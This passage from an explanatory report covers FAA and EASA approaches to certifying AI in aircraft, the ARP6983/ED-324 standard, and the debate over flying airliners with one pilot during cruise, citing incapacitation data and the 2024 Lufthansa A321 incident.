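The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, not a set of requirements, and has no scale of levels like EASA's. The agency prefers to work within existing rules, begin with low-risk uses and learn from them. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" ones, which keep adapting in service and need different safeguards. It also warns against treating AI like a person, because people must remain responsible for the system.

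Embraer's take-off system uses no AI in this sense, but the special conditions proposed for it show how the FAA can approve something its existing rules did not cover. Special conditions can work well for a single product. EASA's general framework takes longer to write, but it should give the next manufacturer a clearer idea of what to prepare.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing a common process for developing and certifying learned components. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee began work in 2019, and the standard was still a draft in 2025. The first edition is meant for networks that finish their training before approval. If the U.S. and European regulators both accept it, a manufacturer could use much of the same evidence for both, as it does now with DO-178C.

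### Should one pilot fly an airliner?

Some manufacturers have proposed using automation to fly airliners with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Long flights that now carry three or four pilots might then need only two. A later step would be to have only one pilot for the whole flight.

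A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that the first arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. It identified risks from incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking and the loss of a colleague's checks. EASA has since turned to studying "smart cockpit" technology that might help crews of two.

Pilots' unions oppose the idea altogether, arguing that a second pilot notices mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and can take over at once. An Australian study of incidents between 2010 and 2014 found that a pilot on a large airliner became incapacitated about once in 34,000 flights. At that rate, the 38.7 million airline flights made worldwide in 2025 would have included more than 1,100 cases. Many would have been stomach upsets that a pilot could perhaps have worked through, but the figure is far too high for a system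 that depends on one person.

Supporters reply that automation can fly the cruise safely while the resting pilot returns. On 17 February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville left the cockpit, and the copilot lost consciousness. For about ten minutes nobody was able to fly the aircraft, but the autopilot held it steady. The captain eventually got back in and diverted to Madrid. The flight shows that a pilot's incapacitation does not have to cause an accident if nothing else goes wrong before help arrives.

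An airliner version of Autoland could in principle deal with a pilot's incapacitation, but it would not replace the second pilot's judgement. Having more pilots in the cockpit does not guarantee that someone will notice a problem, since three pilots missed the falling speed near Amsterdam. But on Lion Air 043, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the captain that the aircraft was diving.
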